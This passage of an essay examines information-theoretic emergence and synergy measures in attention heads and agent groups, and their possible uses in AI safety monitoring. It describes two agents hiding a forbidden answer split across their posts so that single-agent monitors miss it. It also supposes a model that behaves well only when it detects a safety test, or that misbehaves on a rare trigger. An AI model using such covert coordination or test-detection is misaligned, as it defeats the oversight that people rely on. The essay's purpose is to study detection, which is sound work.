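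The models answered prompts from six categories, ranging from grammar correction to creative writing, and wrote 100 tokens each time. At every token, the researchers recorded the overall size of each head's output as a single number. For each pair of heads, they calculated how much information stayed synergistic from one token to the next and how much stayed redundant. They ranked the heads on both quantities and subtracted one rank from the other.

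Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. The experts in DeepSeek showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, a model with public training snapshots, the pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually, so it does not follow from the architecture alone. The ranking is relative, so a high rank does not mean that a head's interactions contain more synergy than redundancy.

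Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then disabled heads one after another. Starting with the most synergistic heads changed the model's next-token predictions more than disabling heads in random order. They also added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads and gave the models a mathematics test. Accuracy fell more than with noise in random heads, and noise in redundant heads reduced it the least.

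This is good evidence that the ranking picks out heads that matter for behaviour, but weaker evidence that they matter because of their synergy. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the researchers drew the random heads from the whole model, so the middle layers might just be more important. Comparing the synergistic heads with less synergistic ones from the same layers would help separate the two explanations.

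In a further experiment, the researchers trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of heads. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, training the synergistic half beat training a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and training the redundant half by about 5 standard deviations. When the model learned from worked solutions instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that synergy helps with generalising rather than memorising, but they tested this on one small model and one subject.

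The recordings reduce each head's output from a long list of numbers to its overall size, and they omit the layers between the attention layers, which contain a large share of a model's parameters. The study also doesn't identify a macro variable. It locates joint information in the middle layers but doesn't show what that information is about or whether any summary of the heads predicts its own future.

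Other studies of attention heads are hard to compare with this one. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports redundancy in every group of three heads it covers in GPT-2, BERT and a third model. Those heads were in early layers, where Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found redundancy, so the results are compatible. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two pairwise quantities to choose heads for removal, but its score is the difference between their average amounts rather than their ranks. If redundancy varies much more than synergy, that score will mostly reflect redundancy.

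Even the meaning of "redundant" varies. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, uses two definitions. Under the first, a head is redundant if replacing its output makes little difference, and under the second, if its information barely changes when the researchers add image or text tokens. Neither definition requires several heads to carry the same information.

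### Groups of agents

Whole agents are the easiest parts to identify. In an experiment that Riedl and Rosas summarise, Riedl had groups of ten language-model agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

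Riedl randomly assigned groups of agents to three conditions. In the first, the agents received plain instructions. In the second, each agent was given a persona. In the third, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do. The macro variable was the group's error. Whole-parts emergence and the synergy between pairs of agents were both significantly above zero after corrections for estimation bias.

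The groups with plain instructions also showed strong synergy over time, although their members barely coordinated. Personas led to stable differences between agents, with some consistently guessing lower than others. Only the agents told to think about the others also complemented one another in pursuit of the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both. A group therefore needed some shared direction as well as different roles.

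## What the measures could add to AI safety, and the objections

Most experiments on neural networks concern learning and performance, so the case for emergence measures in AI safety rests mainly on arguments about what the measures might do. People have at least three uses in mind.

### Finding the right scale

In his essay on the new version of his theory, Hoel writes that the research "even has important implications for AI safety". His brief explanation is that neural networks are black boxes, and that opening them will require knowing what causes what in terms of a few summary quantities. He doesn't say which risks this would reduce.

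A post on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a longer argument for coarse descriptions. It compares large neural networks to ecosystems and brains, and suggests that they are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. If so, tracing the circuits inside an AI may not reveal how it will behave in a new environment, at least in the time available. Coarser models could still predict some things correctly. For example, an ecologist can't work out which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest canopy, but may be able to predict the forest's overall mix of species.

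The post also warns that such predictions are limited, and usually give the direction of a change but not its size. The coarse models it recommends come from game theory, and it doesn't mention emergence measures. It argues for looking for coarse descriptions but leaves open how to find them. The measures might help with this, since an analyst can use them to rank candidate macro variables.

To be useful, the ranking would have to predict behaviour. Suppose a macro variable that combines 40 attention heads scores well. A simple model based on that variable should predict the network's answers to new prompts better than an equally simple model based on, say, the 40 heads with the largest outputs. Changing the variable should also change the answers in the way the model predicts.

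There may be no such variable to find. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe a language model's mechanisms faithfully, even in fairly simple contexts. But a coarse model doesn't have to be faithful in every detail. A safety team might be content with one that predicted nothing except when a language model will deceive its users.

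### Detecting a reorganisation during training

LessWrong's reference page *Emergent Behavior (Emergence)* describes the concern that AI models may cross an unexpected threshold as they grow and start to behave differently, and gives this as a reason to study other complex systems where this happens. Developers might use an emergence measure as an alarm, tracking it during training and running extra safety tests whenever it changed sharply.

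Some evidence that networks do reorganise comes from double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls as the network gets larger, then rises, then falls again. Krakauer and colleagues don't count this pattern itself as emergence, because ordinary linear regression can produce it too. They are more persuaded by Guth and Ménard, who found that the structure of the network's weights changes at the peak of the error. Before the change, a few directions account for most of the variation in the weights, and the variation along the rest falls off exponentially. Afterwards, the variation falls off much more slowly and has no typical scale.

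So there may be something for an alarm to detect, but Guth and Ménard found it by looking at the weights directly. It also coincided with a peak in the error, which developers can see anyway. To be useful, a score would have to change before the ordinary curves do, or when they don't change at all, and predict something specific, such as a model starting to behave differently in safety tests than in normal use. The existing experiments are not very encouraging. In the small networks of 2020, effective information changed most while the error was falling fastest, and in Pythia-1B the synergy pattern appeared gradually.

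### Seeing what groups of agents do together

Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, points to a different kind of risk in a LessWrong comment. She mentions "emergent risk" and "multi-multi" settings, in which many people and many AI systems interact, and says researchers have not yet articulated these concerns clearly. She doesn't propose a measure, but this is the kind of risk that the mathematics of synergy fits best.

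Two agents could pass a forbidden yes-or-no answer to a third by splitting it between their posts. The first posts a random bit. The second posts the same bit for "no" and the opposite bit for "yes". If both answers are equally likely, each agent's posts look like coin flips, so someone who monitors only one agent learns nothing about the answer. Someone who compares the two posts learns the answer, so together they carry one bit of pure synergy. To measure that synergy, however, the monitor needs a record of the answer, or of what the third agent does after reading the posts.

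A useful score would have to predict harmful outcomes that monitors of single agents miss, without flagging every team that works well. Riedl's guessing game suggests this will be hard. Groups that barely coordinated still showed strong synergy over time, and synergy alone did not predict whether a group succeeded.

### Yudkowsky's charge that "emergence" explains nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, criticized how people use the word "emergence" long before anyone applied these formulas to neural networks. In his post "The Futility of Emergence", published on 26 August 2007, he complains about people who say that intelligence is emergent as if that explained it. After this answer, he writes, "the phenomenon is still a mystery". He accepts the statement that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, because general relativity supplies a specific mathematical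 model, but he objects to using "emergence" in place of a model.

*Emergence Spirals*, a reply posted 18 years later, accepts that people overuse the word "emergence" but defends describing things at the macro level. It gives the example of eyes, which are said to have evolved independently in more than 20 species and have different components, but can all sensibly be called eyes because they do the same job. Commenters disagreed about whether this answers Yudkowsky's criticism. One complained that he had argued only with weak opponents. Another had searched for "the power of emergence" and found respectable writers using the word in the way he describes. That commenter also objected that inventing a different concept and giving it the same name doesn't answer the original criticism.

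The same objection could be made to the measures, but it applies to them less than to the loose word "emergence". Whole-parts emergence can be zero, so a claim that a variable passes the test can be wrong. Two analysts who agree on the parts, the macro variable and the data should also get the same result.

A score on one of these measures still doesn't explain a model's behavior. Saying that a model deceived its user because it scored 0.6 bits is no better than saying it did so because of emergence. In the parity system, the explanation is the rule that keeps parity constant. An analyst can learn from the score of 1 bit that there is something to explain in the joint state, but someone then has to find the rule.

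### What a high score leaves open

The measures are calculated from probabilities alone, so they don't show whether what a model tracks is harmless or dangerous. Suppose the parity of two units tracks whether the conversation is in French in one language model, and whether the prompt comes from a safety test in another. The first is harmless, while the second could allow a model to behave well only when someone is checking. If the probabilities are the same, both models get the same scores.

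Harmless machines should often score highly too, because, as Krakauer and colleagues point out, ignoring microscopic detail is part of good engineering. A pocket calculator, for example, has to give the same answer despite small electrical fluctuations in its circuits.

The best reply is that an auditor can use a score to decide where to look, then use other methods to establish what is there. Experiments by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give this some support, because disabling synergistic attention heads had a larger effect than disabling randomly chosen ones. But random heads are a weak baseline. An auditor could also rank heads by how much the output changes when each one is disabled, without calculating any synergy. The score would be worth calculating only if its top 50 heads contained more of the structure that matters for safety than the top 50 from this simpler ranking.

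Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring a local mechanism as well as a global property. In a language model, success at a task has to come with new coarse-grained representations in the part of the network responsible for that success. The study of attention heads meets part of this standard because it connects synergistic heads with accuracy in mathematics, but it doesn't identify a representation that the heads form together.

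A safety team might reply that if a rising score reliably preceded dangerous behaviour, they would use it whether or not the cause deserved to be called emergence. That seems right, but a warning sign that nobody understands could stop working in the next model without anyone noticing. Knowing the mechanism, as Krakauer and colleagues ask, would help the team judge whether the sign still applies.

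### Averages and rare failures

The scores discussed so far are averages over many moments, and *Flickering Emergences* (2022) shows that such averages can hide brief exceptions. A flock of starlings usually moves as a unit, but the birds may scatter when a predator appears, and for a moment the flock's past predicts its future poorly. The average score over a long recording can still be high.

Mutual information is the average of a local value, which can be calculated for every single step:

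i(v; v′) = log₂ [P(v, v′) / (P(v) × P(v′))]

Here v and v′ are the macro variable's actual values before and after the step. The local value is negative if that pair of values is less likely than it would be if v and v′ were independent. In that case, anyone who used v to predict v′ would have been misled.

The parity system shows the effect if parity now occasionally flips. Single bits still predict nothing, so the average is also the whole-parts score:

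| How often parity flips | Average score | Local value when parity persists | Local value when it flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1 bit | 1 bit | – |
| 1 step in 100 | 0.92 bits | 0.99 bits | −5.6 bits |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 0.99 bits | 1.00 bits | −9.0 bits |

The rarer the failure, the less it lowers the average. This is a serious problem for safety, because the case that matters may be the one prompt in a thousand where a model departs from its usual behavior.

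*Flickering Emergences* finds the same effect with Hoel's approach, in a network of four on-off elements grouped into two pairs. On average, the macro level scores higher for its size than the micro level. But for some transitions, the micro state gives a little correct information about what comes next while the macro state gives misleading information. The paper argues that any measure based on information between present and future will have this property, and that dynamical independence probably will too.

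It also argues that flickering should not disqualify the measures, as long as people take it into account. A monitor could follow the local values instead of the average and treat a strongly negative one as an alarm. The value of −9 bits in the last row of the table would be easy to notice. But the monitor can compute the value only after the step has happened, and many surprising steps are harmless, such as a user changing the subject. The probabilities also have to come from recordings. A recording of 1,000 steps would contain about one such flip, and if a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger that nobody has tried, the recording contains no example of it.

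### Spychala's comment and a possible test

Spychala suggests a way to settle some of this in a LessWrong comment on the dialogue about complex systems research that Ammann published on 1 December 2023. Spychala probably wrote the comment that winter, judging by where Ammann's reply falls among her other comments.

Ammann's partner in the dialogue, Oliver Habryka of the team that runs LessWrong, suspected that complex-systems thinking is usually a trap. Several times he had worked hard to understand researchers in the field, only to conclude that they weren't really saying anything. He also thought that a field makes progress when its members share methods for settling disagreements, and that interdisciplinary work often lacks them. Ammann conceded that some of the work is hollow, but answered that the better work does share methods, which come from physics, network science and the study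 of dynamical systems. She also saw an advantage in how it treats a system's surroundings, because researchers who hold the environment fixed may wrongly conclude that everything driving a system's behaviour is inside it.

Spychala agreed that some accounts of complex systems are "frustratingly vague". She wanted researchers to apply complex-systems methods and rival methods to the same problem in the same computational environment, and compare the answers, "ideally with a clear idea of what constitutes a 'better' answer". Single comparisons of this kind exist in economics, but she wanted something much more comprehensive and expected it to take a lot of software engineering. Ammann replied that she would like to see this done for questions about AI risk in particular, and thought, but wasn't sure, that the Cooperative AI Foundation was doing related work.

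Spychala's own library, ComplexPy, is a step in this direction, but so far it includes no rival method from outside the field.

What follows is a hypothetical illustration of how her standard could apply to emergence measures, with invented numbers. The problem is to spot groups of AI agents that secretly coordinate to break a rule. Researchers record 2,000 groups at work, using half of the recordings to tune the methods and half to test them. In 50 of the 1,000 test groups, they have told some agents to coordinate secretly. In many of the other groups the agents cooperate openly on permitted tasks, so a method that merely detects teamwork will fail. Each method receives the first half of every recording and rates how suspicious the group is:

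- whole-parts emergence of the group's error, corrected for shared information
- the average correlation between the agents' actions
- the highest rating that a monitor gives to any single agent
- a standard classifier trained on all the agents' actions
- a language model that reads the full transcript

The better method is the one that catches more of the 50 groups while raising at most 19 false alarms among the other 950. Suppose the four simpler methods together catch 30. If adding the emergence score raises this to 31, the difference could easily be luck, but 42 would be a substantial gain. The researchers would have to choose the macro variable before seeing the test recordings.

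If the secret coordination lasts for only two turns, an average over the whole recording may miss it, so the researchers should also try local values. If the agents use the trick with the two bits, neither a monitor of single agents nor a plain correlation will detect it. A flexible classifier can learn the trick from examples, however, which might make the emergence score unnecessary. The fairest test of whether the score adds anything would use a form of coordination that appears only in the test recordings, because a classifier may fail on tricks absent from its training examples, while whole-parts emergence needs no examples of bad behaviour.
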